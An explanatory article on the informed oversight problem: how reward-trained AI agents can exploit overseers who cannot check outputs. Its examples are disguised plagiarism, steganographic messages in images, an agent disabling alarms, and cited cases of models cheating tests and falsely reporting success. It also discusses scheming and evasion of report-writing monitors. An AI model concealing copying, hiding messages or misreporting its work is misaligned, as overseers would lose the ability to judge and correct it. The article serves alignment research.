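# Training AI by reward when the overseer cannot check the output: plagiarism and the informed oversight problem

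## The problem: a reward given by someone who cannot tell

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what a system produces and then adjusting the system to make high-scoring work more likely. If the person or program giving the scores cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, this training can teach the system to produce work that only looks good. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, named this the informed oversight problem in 2016. The standard example is plagiarism. A system asked for an original essay can reword an old one, and a reader who wants to be sure the essay is original has to search through everything the system might have copied.

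### Reward as a judgement

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the *agent*, receives a task *x* and produces an output *y*, such as an essay, a program or a move in a game. The output receives a numerical score, called the *reward*. A learning algorithm then slightly adjusts the agent's internal settings to make high-reward outputs more likely, and the process repeats.

In a game, the rules supply the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that most useful work has no built-in score, because whether a piece of software or an answered email is any good depends on what the user wanted. An *overseer* therefore has to judge the work, and the overseer's score becomes the agent's reward. The overseer may be a person, an AI model or a person working with one.

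For a language model the update has a simple form, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) relates to ordinary training on text. In ordinary training the algorithm raises the probability of texts in a given collection. In reinforcement learning it raises the probability of texts that the model itself has just written, and it weights each of them by its reward. If π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the agent answers task *x* with output *y*, and B(*x*, *y*) is the overseer's score, then each output pushes the agent's settings by an amount proportional to

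B(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where the second factor is the direction in which the settings must move to make *y* more likely. Probabilities add up to one, so outputs with above-average scores gain at the expense of the rest. The score is the only judgement of quality in the formula. Whether the agent reasoned its way to *y* or copied it makes no difference to the update unless it makes a difference to the score.

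People are too slow to score every output that training requires, so developers usually train a separate *reward model* to do it. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to predict such preferences. Its predictions then serve as the agent's rewards. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a crucial tool for building the latest systems.

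A reward model can be wrong about what its human teachers would have preferred, and an agent trained on it will find those errors. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model, so that it received no further human feedback, and trained a new agent on it. During training, the model's predicted reward rose while the real game score plummeted. A known remedy is to keep people giving feedback during training, so that they notice the exploit and mark it down, which corrects the model. But this works only if people can see what is wrong. If they can't, more feedback only trains the reward model to match their mistaken judgments more closely.

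### Christiano's arrangement

In March 2016, Christiano described a setup that leaves out the reward model and nearly everything else that could go wrong. Agent A produces an output *y*, and overseer B looks at it and scores it. The user cares about U, the true quality of the output, which may differ from B's score. Christiano assumed that B wants what the user wants and is more capable than A. The question is how B should reward A so that A does its best at U.

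jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki page by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the same arrangement into symbols and added the condition under which it works. Suppose B's score is an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means roughly that the score may be wrong but A has no way of predicting how. Then A cannot do better than to aim at true quality, since from where A stands a higher expected score and higher expected quality are the same thing. The condition fails when A knows something about *y* that B does not. A produced *y*, and the computation that led to it may contain facts that B never came across, however clever B is in general.

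The problem is interesting because B can give the wrong reward even though we assume it is better than A and on the user's side. If B were careless or ill-disposed, the obvious advice would be to find a better overseer.

### Plagiarism

Christiano's example was an agent that has to write novel critical analyses. The agent can instead reword somebody else's published analysis and submit it. B may be a better critic than the agent and can correctly judge that the analysis is good, but still not know that it was copied. If the user wanted a new analysis, the score is high even though U is low.

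*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) moved the example to fiction. Its system learns from a corpus of human novels and is asked to write original ones. By many measures, the system is much less intelligent than the human who evaluates it. It could still plagiarise a novel, and perhaps run it through a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds no match. A human with the two books side by side would see the copying at once, so the only difficulty is finding the second book. Taylor and colleagues concluded that being cleverer than the system is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

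The copyist needs only one source, but an overseer who does not know which one may have to search a whole library. Taylor also made this point in a talk for a general audience, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017). Greater intelligence shortens the search only so far, because the overseer is missing a fact about where the text came from.

Much of the hope for training by judgement rests on the opposite relation. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Their example is the research paper, since writing an excellent one takes brilliance and hard work, while peer reviewers assess papers routinely. That is plausible for clarity or for the soundness of an experiment. But they also want the reviewing system to confirm that the paper is novel, and that depends on what every other paper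 contains. The same output can be easy to evaluate in one respect and very hard in another, and U usually depends on both.

### When copying pays

A small calculation shows how good the overseer's detection has to be. Suppose an agent can respond to a writing task in two ways. Honest work scores 0.7. Disguised copying scores 0.9 if the overseer does not notice, because the agent copies from accomplished authors, and 0 if the overseer does. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer catches a copy. Copying then earns 0.9 × (1 − *p*) on average, and it beats honest work whenever

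0.9 × (1 − *p*) > 0.7, that is, whenever *p* < 2/9, or about 22%.

An overseer who catches one copy in ten therefore trains the agent to plagiarize, because copying earns 0.81 on average and honest work earns 0.7. If the user puts no value on copied text, then as the agent shifts from honest work to copying, its average score rises from 0.7 to 0.81, which looks like progress to the overseer, while the average true quality falls from 0.7 to zero.

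The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the honest score to the score of an unnoticed copy, so it rises as the agent's honest work gets worse. An agent whose own writing earns 0.85 stops gaining from plagiarism once the overseer catches about 6% of copies, whereas one whose own writing earns 0.45 gains from it until the overseer catches half. The incentive to plagiarize is therefore strongest on the tasks the agent does worst, which tend to be the ones where an improvement would be worth the most.

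Heavier punishment helps, within limits. If a detected copy loses the agent 1 point instead of earning nothing, the share of copies the overseer must catch to deter copying drops from 22% to about 10.5%. An overseer who catches only one copy in a hundred would need a penalty of more than 19 points. But if that overseer also flags one honest text in a hundred, the penalty falls on both kinds of work equally often, and copying again earns more than honest work, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty can deter copying only if the overseer flags copies more often than honest work, so no penalty helps an overseer who cannot tell them apart.

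None of this requires an agent that intends to deceive. Take an agent that copies with probability *q* and otherwise works honestly. Under the update rule above, the average push towards copying is proportional to

*q* × (1 − *q*) × [0.9 × (1 − *p*) − 0.7].

The bracket is the difference in average score between copied and original work, and its sign alone determines whether copying becomes more or less frequent. The agent doesn't need a concept of plagiarism or a model of the overseer. It only has to copy occasionally, perhaps because a passage it absorbed in earlier training fits the task. If it never copies, the algorithm has no copying to reinforce. If it does copy and the copies score better than the rest, copying becomes more frequent, and the push toward copying grows until the agent copies half the time. An agent that understood what the overseer can and cannot see might reach the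 same behaviour sooner.

The same selection applies to ordinary mistakes. Training removes the errors that overseers notice, because those errors lower the reward, and leaves the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a reviewer's record with human authors is a poor guide to how reliably they will catch a trained agent's errors, because the human authors' errors were not selected for getting past that reviewer.

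### Costly feedback and tampering

Two other problems in reward-based training resemble this one, and the remedies for them don't carry over.

The first is that good feedback can take too much time to give. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, called this *scalable oversight* and explained it with an office-cleaning robot. The developers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after closely inspecting the result for a few hours. They do not have those hours for every training example, so they rely on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. One proposed remedy is to do the thorough evaluation on a small fraction of occasions and let the agent learn which of the quick signals predict its result. The robot then learns to clean rather than sweep the mess under the rug, because a thorough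 inspection would occasionally find the hidden mess.

Even a thorough inspection may fail to reveal that a novel is plagiarised. The overseer can spend weeks on the text instead of hours and still think just as highly of it. Taylor and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight, which concerns expensive feedback, from informed oversight, which concerns complex and potentially deceptive systems, where feedback need not be expensive. Plagiarism blurs this distinction a little, since an overseer with an unlimited budget could compare the novel with every book in existence. The distinction is clearer in their other example, where the agent hides an encrypted message in the random-looking details of a picture, and the overseer has no effective test to apply even to a single picture. The term "scalable oversight" has also broadened since 2016. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* names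 it as a leading candidate for training agents on tasks that are hard to supervise, and those tasks include much of what Christiano had in mind.

The other related problem is tampering with the reward itself. Leike and colleagues distinguish *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high marks to bad behaviour, from *reward tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by changing the code or the stored number. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls such interference "wireheading". The example in the talk that MIRI published is a robot that should make a sandwich for a human who presses a reward button, but gets more reward by taking the button and pressing it itself. Taylor treated tampering as a separate research problem from informed oversight. A plagiarist does not interfere with the reward process.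 The overseer sees the actual output and gives a sincere opinion of it, and the agent receives the score that the overseer meant to give. Secure hardware and software protect against tampering, but they would not stop the plagiarist from getting its 0.9.

Manipulation of the overseer falls somewhere between the two. Taylor's talk lists it, next to plagiarism, among the reasons why a human may fail to reward a story correctly, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats coercion of a human who gives rewards as tampering. The practical difference is whether the overseer could score correctly if given the missing information. With plagiarism they could, because an overseer who saw the source would give the story a score of zero.

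### Where the problem came from

Christiano came to the question through his own proposal for what he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the actions that a human overseer would rate highly, and its designers never have to write down a complete goal for it. The proposal requires an overseer whose ratings are worth following, and he examined this requirement in blog posts in February and March 2016. The post that named the informed oversight problem was online by 24 March, when jessicat linked to it.

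MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, took up the problem the same year. Taylor and colleagues made it one of the eight topics in their research agenda and said Christiano had strongly influenced it. They widened the question from how to score an action to how to train systems whose actions an overseer can accurately assess, and repeated his suggestion that the agent submit a report with its work. They thought much more research was needed to determine what kind of formal or statistical guarantee would justify confidence in an overseer's assessment.

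## Theory: why a more capable overseer is not enough

Christiano was optimistic at first. In February 2016, a month before he named the informed oversight problem, he argued that if the overseer knows everything the agent knows, an agent that maximises its expected score also maximises true quality as well as it can. This argument holds for ideal reasoners but fails for real ones, even if the overseer is made more capable.

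### When the overseer knows everything the agent knows

Let *a* stand for everything the agent knows and *b* for everything the overseer knows, and suppose that *b* includes all of *a*. Both are perfect Bayesian reasoners, which means that they start from the same probabilities and revise them on new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. The overseer scores each output with its best estimate of true quality:

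B(*x*, *y*) = E[U(*x*, *y*) | *b*],

where E[… | *b*] is the average over everything that *b* leaves open. The agent may not be able to predict this score, because the overseer may know more than it does. But it can form an expectation of the score:

E[B(*x*, *y*) | *a*] = E[ E[U(*x*, *y*) | *b*] | *a* ] = E[U(*x*, *y*) | *a*].

The last step is a standard rule of probability. Your best guess at what a better-informed person will estimate is the same as your best guess at the quantity itself. So the output the agent expects to score highest is also the one it expects to have the highest quality. The agent may still choose badly for lack of information, but the reward never gives it a reason to choose an output it expects to be worse.

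Suppose the agent can submit one of two paragraphs. The first is plain and certainly worth 0.6. The second is brilliant, but the agent may have unknowingly copied it from memory. It is worth 1 if it is original and 0 if it is a copy, and both the agent and the overseer put the chance of a copy at 20%. The overseer scores the plain paragraph 0.6 and the brilliant one 0.8, which is its expected quality, so the agent submits the brilliant one. Now suppose the overseer can recognise every copy while the agent still recognises none. The brilliant paragraph will score either 1 or 0, but the agent still expects 0.8, so it makes the same correct choice.

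In the reverse case, the agent recognises copies and the overseer does not. The agent knows that its brilliant paragraph is a copy and worth nothing, but submitting it still earns 0.8, while the plain one earns 0.6. The agent therefore earns a higher reward by submitting worthless work, even though the overseer's estimate was reasonable given what it knew.

A shrewd overseer would anticipate this. If the agent can produce copies whenever it likes, the 20% figure no longer holds, and an overseer who thinks that a share *c* of brilliant paragraphs are copies should score them 1 − *c*. Once *c* passes 40%, copying earns less than plain writing, but so does original brilliant work, because both get the same score.

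Christiano later restated the argument without the probabilities. Suppose users would trust the overseer's opinion over the agent's on every question, a condition he called universality. If the agent picks one action over another, the first must have the higher score, so the overseer must think it better, and so must users who trust the overseer. This version shows that the overseer has to be the better authority on each particular thing the agent knows, which being a better reasoner in general does not guarantee.

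### What the agent learns by searching

A perfect Bayesian reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so an overseer of this kind with the agent's data would know everything the agent could work out. Real reasoners have to compute these consequences, and different reasoners compute different ones. An agent that tries and rejects hundreds of candidates before settling on *y* learns facts about *y* along the way, such as which book a sentence came from.

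Multiplication is the simplest case. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but recovering them from their product can be infeasible with every known method. A far better mathematician who sees only the product may therefore be unable to find the factors that the person who multiplied them already knows.

The examples on jessicat's page all have this form. In one, the agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku puzzle in such a way that the rest can still be completed. It solves the whole puzzle and submits a piece of the solution. The overseer is the better solver and can find solutions of its own, but most of them disagree with the agent's piece, and it cannot tell whether the piece belongs to any solution at all. (A computer settles this at once for a newspaper Sudoku. The example needs a much larger grid with many solutions.)

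Another example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to run backwards. SHA-256, the standard one, turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. The user wants a string that is the function's value for some input beginning with 111. The agent picks such an input, computes the value and submits it. The overseer sees only the 256 bits and cannot tell whether they came from such an input. In a second version, the user wants a string that is *not* the value of any short input beginning with 111. The agent is supposed to pick a string at random, but if it instead computes the function on a random input beginning with 111, the overseer cannot tell the difference.

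In the last example, the picture with a hidden message, the overseer faces the same dilemma as the one who marked down all brilliant paragraphs. The user wants cat pictures without secret text, but the overseer cannot tell which pictures are clean, so it has to give them all the same score, as jessicat points out. A high score rewards hidden messages, and a low score fails to reward clean pictures.

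### A cheat that takes one query

A toy model shows how one-sided the contest can be. Let O be an oracle, a function that anyone can query one input at a time but nobody can inspect. It returns a 256-bit string for every input. The task *x* is an 8-bit string, and the overseer accepts an output *y* if O(*y*) begins with *x*.

The oracle's values are random except for a back door. For any 64-bit string *z*, if *y* = O(*zxx*), where *zxx* is *z* followed by two copies of *x*, then O(*y*) always begins with *x*. The user wants a *y* that the agent found by honest search and puts no value on one found through the back door.

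An honest agent tries strings until one works. Each has a 1 in 256 chance, so the search takes 256 queries on average. A cheating agent picks any *z* and makes one query. The overseer's acceptance test also takes one query, and both agents' outputs pass it.

To expose the cheat, the overseer has to find a *z* for which O(*zxx*) = *y*. Because the values are random, it can do no better than try each *z* in turn, up to 2⁶⁴ of them. Trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 585 years. An overseer with a million times the honest agent's 256 queries would succeed about once in 72 billion attempts.

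With a budget of 256 queries, an honest agent finds an acceptable string about 63% of the time, whereas the cheat always works. If an accepted output earns a reward of 1 and an exposed cheat earns 0, cheating earns more on average until the overseer exposes more than 37% of cheats, which requires about 7 billion billion queries per output. Making *z* one bit longer doubles the overseer's work and adds almost nothing to the agent's.

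Real plagiarism is easier to catch than plagiarism in the model. A library of a hundred million documents contains about 2²⁷ possible sources instead of 2⁶⁴, and a reworded text usually still resembles its original, which can guide a search. The model excludes all resemblance by design. It proves that no fixed advantage in capability is enough in general, but it doesn't establish how hard the search is for actual essays.

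### Proving that an output is good, or only that it is bad

If somebody shows the overseer the string *z*, the overseer can confirm with one query that *y* is a cheat. Computer scientists call short, checkable evidence like this a *certificate*. Every cheat in the oracle model has one, but no certificate can show that *y* is honest, because the overseer would have to try every *z* to confirm that none leads to *y*.

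A reply on jessicat's page sorts the examples by this test. With the Sudoku puzzle and the first version of the one-way function, the agent can justify its answer by showing the rest of the grid or the input it used. The overseer can easily get it to do so by giving no reward without such a certificate. An honest agent loses nothing, since it already has one.

In the cat picture and second one-way function examples, there is no short proof that the output is good, only a proof that it is bad. An overseer who insisted on proof that the output is good would have to reject all honest work. Only an agent that has cheated is certain to have the proof that its output is bad, and it would lose its reward by handing that proof over. The reply therefore raises the question of how an overseer could draw out the arguments against an output, and adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both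 sides.

Originality is harder to prove than plagiarism. A single source, placed next to the essay, proves that the essay was copied, but no proof of comparable length shows that no source exists. An author who wrote every word can offer drafts and notes as evidence, but they aren't conclusive because a plagiarist can write those too.

The overseer can fix the problem for the second one-way function by requiring the agent to produce its string in a provably random manner. In the oracle model, the equivalent is to make the agent try the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and submit the first that works. The overseer can then repeat the whole search with about 256 queries, and a back-door string has practically no chance of being among such small numbers. This fix does not carry over to tasks like essay writing, because it needs a single honest procedure that the overseer can repeat with little computation,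 and nobody has a fixed procedure for writing a good essay. jessicat doubted that the idea would generalise to very different problems.

### Does every system trained by reward face this?

A reader told Christiano that original art seemed a small thing to build a research problem on and asked for an example with higher stakes. He described an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The user cannot observe security directly, so the agent gets a high reward when it looks as if no attack took place. The agent then searches for actions that it expects will lead the user to conclude that there was no attack, and disabling the alarms works just as well for this as stopping the attackers. Seeing everything the agent sees does not help the overseer much, because a stream of bits crossing a network connection means almost nothing to someone who cannot interpret it.

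One of the reader's proposed solutions was for the overseer to give low marks to any action whose rationale it does not understand. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent barred from taking them would be much less useful. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it does not.

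The overseer could ask how strongly it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself, but Christiano thought this missed a difference between making a decision and receiving one. People who work out a sophisticated plan normally understand why it works, but they don't gain that understanding just by being handed the plan. He allowed two exceptions, luck and very powerful searches, and considered such searches dangerous for the same reason a trained agent is.

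The reader's most radical suggestion was to drop reward and train the agent to imitate what the overseer would do. Christiano agreed that this removes the problem of what to reward. But he thought the overseer would still need to know what the agent knows, to be sure the trained system was not reasoning towards some aim of its own. He also expected developers who gave up reinforcement learning to fall behind those who kept it, unless it turned out to add nothing.

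Christiano's general claim that anyone who trains a system by reward has to solve this problem is too strong if taken literally. The problem doesn't arise for a finished Sudoku grid or a won game of chess, because the score and the quality are the same thing. Even where they differ, the overseer need not know everything the agent knows. At the scores used earlier, catching 22% of copies was enough to deter copying. Training requires that no bad output the agent can find earns more reward on average than its best honest work. This depends on the agent as well as the overseer. An agent that gets better at searching can find more bad outputs, so a scheme that worked for last year's system can fail for this year's, even with the same overseer.

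In another respect, the claim's requirement is too weak if "what the agent knows" means what it knows when it submits an output. Suppose that 70% of the agent's brilliant paragraphs in an old-fashioned style are copies, that neither party has noticed, and that the overseer keeps scoring them 0.8. The agent isn't hiding anything, but training still moves it towards the old-fashioned style because plain writing scores only 0.6. The average quality of its submissions then drops to 0.3. The learning algorithm pools the scores of thousands of outputs, so it can exploit an error that neither the agent nor the overseer is aware of.

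Christiano made the related point that an agent may absorb complicated regularities from its training data that an overseer with access to the same data is not guaranteed to learn. He therefore doubted that hints from the agent would be enough to bring the overseer up to the agent's level of knowledge.

With those two corrections, the claim holds for hard-to-verify tasks, meaning those where the overseer's score can be wrong in ways that training can exploit. Christiano extended the claim to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system behave unacceptably and then train it to stop. The claim applies there because the developers must be able to recognise unacceptable behaviour when they find it. Christiano later said that informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem.

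### Is checking easier than doing?

Many researchers are more hopeful than these examples suggest, because in ordinary life checking work usually takes less effort than producing it. Jan Leike and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on this assumption. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claimed that it holds for academic research, including research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

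Jason Wei based a forecast on the assumption in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law," the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easier to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. When these conditions hold, a learning algorithm can take many steps, each with a strong signal.

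Originality does badly on this list because readers disagree about where influence ends and copying begins, and a proper check requires a search. An overseer who skips the search is scoring the prose, which is a poor guide to originality. But Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. A searchable index of a library could do the same for essays, if the source is in the library and the copying is only lightly disguised.

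He also gives examples where checking an answer is harder than producing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. When developers train on such tasks anyway, using whatever judgement they have, the system improves at whatever the check measures. This result comes from the copying calculation, since the law does not cover such training.

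In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth disputed the assumption that checking is easier than solving. He argued that much of the intuition for it comes from the computer science question of whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are hard to solve. But this comparison covers only problems already selected for being easy to check.

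Outside that class, checking an output can be harder than producing it. Wentworth's example is the halting problem: it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop.

One reply to the essay argued that this doesn't matter much for delegating work. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and somebody brings you one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very fine instruments to check it, but you can just ask them to make it taller. In the same way, an overseer can send back any program that does not obviously stop. Websites already do something similar. Raw web code is hard to check for harmful content, so they have users write in a simple formatting language instead.

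The equivalent of the taller pile is less clear for originality. An overseer might limit essays to recent subjects, since an essay about last week's election cannot be a straight copy of an older text. But its argument could still come from an old essay about another election.

A defender of Wentworth's essay replied that the halting problem is hard because the checker must handle every possible program, including any that an adversary picks to fool it. Sending back doubtful cases does not help against an adversary who looks for cases that raise no doubt. The defender added that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side answered that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write a paper either, and that delegation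 needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fraud.

Software security brought the two sides closest to an agreement. The optimist conceded that verifying that a program is secure is harder than writing a secure one. In practice, though, it is easy to verify a correct claim that a program contains a particular flaw. The optimist had looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. A sceptic countered that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that are hard to verify, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The optimist replied that we can look at cases where the truth eventually comes out, as it does in security, because someone who claims a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in.

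Another reader was not satisfied, because fixing flaws one at a time never gives the overseer reason to believe that none are left.

Both sides accept that it is usually easy to confirm a flaw and hard to confirm that there are none. According to one further reply, deciding whether a plan is free of hidden messages is more like a problem in the complexity class co-NP than one in NP. In co-NP, a "no" answer has a short proof, but a "yes" answer need not have one. It might be harder still to decide whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to seize power.

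Optimists are right that training by reward does not require certainty that an output is free of flaws. Someone only has to find flaws often enough that producing them lowers the expected reward. But flaws that are easy to confirm can still be hard to find, as plagiarism is. Optimists propose using other AI systems to find them. Debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, uses the same idea.

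### When the work to be checked is safety research

The dispute matters in practice because AI developers hope to hand over much of alignment research to AI systems, and people or other systems would then have to judge that work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this research includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It examines what can go wrong even if the AI systems don't deliberately sabotage the research.

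Bowkis and colleagues separate *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can't define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can recognize one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when people also tend to be wrong about them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

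Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. The safety research produces an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also cannot directly test how the system behaves when the stakes are real, since that would mean giving it a chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well these predict that behaviour. As with copying from a source, one clear demonstration would prove scheming, but there is no short proof of its absence.

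Combining the evidence is a second weak point. Suppose ten studies each report that a system is safe, and each has a one in five chance of clearing a system that is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in ten million. But if the one in five is the chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, they all fail together and the chance stays at one in five. The overall conclusion can therefore be badly overconfident even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes.

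They also expect mistakes that human reviewers do not think to look for. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. The paper cites figures from developers' own reports as evidence that AI systems already produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show a tendency to cover up failure, but the developers could count these cases only because they knew the tasks were impossible. The paper is mainly concerned with errors that nobody can count, and it supports that concern with reasons rather than measurements. It acknowledges that many present errors are relatively easy to catch.

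Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is more hopeful about the same plan. Carlsmith agrees that conceptual work is particularly hard to evaluate, because the main way to check it is to have people think about it, which is a comparatively weak test. Experimental work is easier to judge, though still harder than tasks where success means raising a score. He therefore suggests automating experimental work first and using it to test and improve methods for evaluating everything else. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that experiments also require judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and what a result implies.

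Developers could try two ways to train systems for tasks that people judge badly. One is to train on easier tasks and trust that the ability will carry over. For example, a system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But developers who can't evaluate the new designs can't measure whether the ability carried over. The other way is to break a hard judgement into easier ones that people can make reliably. Experts will still disagree about some of the pieces, and existing schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine pieces whose errors are correlated.

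Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how much either approach helps through experiments in which someone other than the overseer knows the right answer. Non-experts could judge work that an expert can mark, or AI systems could attempt research questions that people settled after the systems' training cutoff.

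## Theory: making the agent explain its own work

A plagiarist knows where its text came from, so an overseer who cannot search the library could try asking it. In 2016 Christiano suggested training the agent to submit with each output a *report* containing the information the overseer needs to judge that output. For an essay, the report might list every work the agent drew on.

The difficulty is getting an honest report from an agent that earns more without one. Christiano considered paying for information. Let *r* be the report and Info(*r*) a measure of how much it tells the overseer. The agent's reward becomes

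B(*x*, *y*, *r*) + λ × Info(*r*),

where λ is the price that the developers pay for each unit of information.

### No price works

Suppose that Info(*r*) counts the sources listed in the report, and that the overseer reads the report before scoring the essay. As in the earlier example, original work scores 0.7 and concealed copying scores 0.9. The report lists no sources in either case. If the agent discloses its copying, the report lists five sources, but the overseer gives the essay only 0.2.

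| What the agent does | Overseer's score | Sources listed | Reward at λ = 0.05 | Reward at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes original work | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copies and conceals it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copies and discloses it | 0.2 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

Disclosed copying scores higher than concealed copying when 0.2 + 5λ exceeds 0.9, which means λ must be above 0.14. Training then rewards derivative work, while at lower values of λ it rewards concealment. Original work scores lower than concealed copying whatever the value of λ, because neither lists a source and so λ affects neither score. A high λ also encourages padding. At λ = 0.2, an essay stitched together from twenty sources earns 4 points even if the overseer gives it nothing.

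The developers could instead reward the agent for truthfully stating that it used no sources. But an agent that conceals its plagiarism will make the same statement and get the same reward, since the overseer cannot check it. If the overseer catches more than 22% of concealed copies, original work earns the most reward as long as λ is below 0.1. This is also true at λ = 0, so in this example detection is enough by itself and the reward for the statement adds nothing.

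Christiano's objection does not depend on these numbers. If the reward for information is too small, the agent will favour methods that look good and leave them unexplained. It will favour methods that are easy to explain but don't work very well if the reward is too large. There may be no setting that avoids both problems.

### Splitting the writer from the explainer

The trade-off arises because one agent earns both rewards, so one variant has a second model write the report. This model reads the agent's computation and earns only Info(*r*), so it loses no reward by revealing that the agent's work is copied.

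The second model does have to understand the agent's computation, though, which the learning algorithm never shaped to be readable. It may need to be as capable as the agent or more so, which adds to the compute required. If the two are trained together, the agent's score falls whenever the second model exposes a copy, so the learning algorithm favours ways of copying that the second model cannot trace.

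Another variant keeps a single agent but separates the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the agent's settings. The overseer's score adjusts only the part that writes the essay, and Info(*r*) adjusts only the part that writes the report. In theory, this solves the example. When an essay contains copied text, a report that lists five sources earns 5λ and a blank one earns nothing, so any positive λ is enough to produce disclosure. The essay-writing part then gets 0.2 for copying and 0.7 for original work.

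The solution works only while the reporting part can detect every copy. The essay-writing part still scores 0.9 for any copy the reporting part misses, so training selects for those copies, as it did with the second model. The two parts also usually share most of their settings, so an adjustment that raises the essay's score can make the report worse.

Taylor and colleagues raised a problem that comes before any question of incentives, which is what form the agent's report should take. A list of sources is the right report for detecting plagiarism, but it would not reveal a secret message hidden in the text. If the agent could also commit a third offence that nobody thought of, it is unclear what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose all three. A free-form report lets the agent mention anything, but the overseer then needs to know which omissions to worry about.

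### Explanations that spoil the trick

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (2017), William Saunders tried to remove the conflict between giving a good explanation and getting a good score. The overseer scores each output before reading its explanation, using what it has learned from earlier explanations. It then rewards the explanation only to the extent that it learns something new from it.

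The first time the agent passes off a reworded text as its own, the essay scores 0.9, and the agent gets a bonus for explaining how it was done. Explaining can't lower the essay's score, which is already fixed. The overseer then knows the trick, so the next such essay scores badly and its explanation earns no bonus. Original work, which scores 0.7, becomes the better choice. Each output is a separate episode, and the agent gains nothing in one episode from rewards in another, so it has no reason to keep the trick secret for later use, as a far-sighted agent might.

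This works only if an explanation covers a whole class of outputs. The explanation "I copied this from a certain novel" protects the overseer only against copying from that novel, so an agent with a library of a hundred million documents could collect the first-time reward a hundred million times. An explanation of the rewording method is far more useful, especially if it describes the signs to look for in a record of the agent's computation.

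Saunders listed three weaknesses. First, explaining becomes hard to learn because each type of explanation is rewarded only once. Second, the agent may be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it well, and until then nobody can detect anything wrong. Third, some deceptive actions may have no explanation that generalises.

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* described an experiment that would measure an agent's honesty. The agent must censor data so that nobody can work out a sensitive variable from it, while keeping the data as close to the original as possible. The overseer sees the variable's true values for half of a batch and tries to predict them for the other half. The agent's reward rises as the overseer's predictions get worse.

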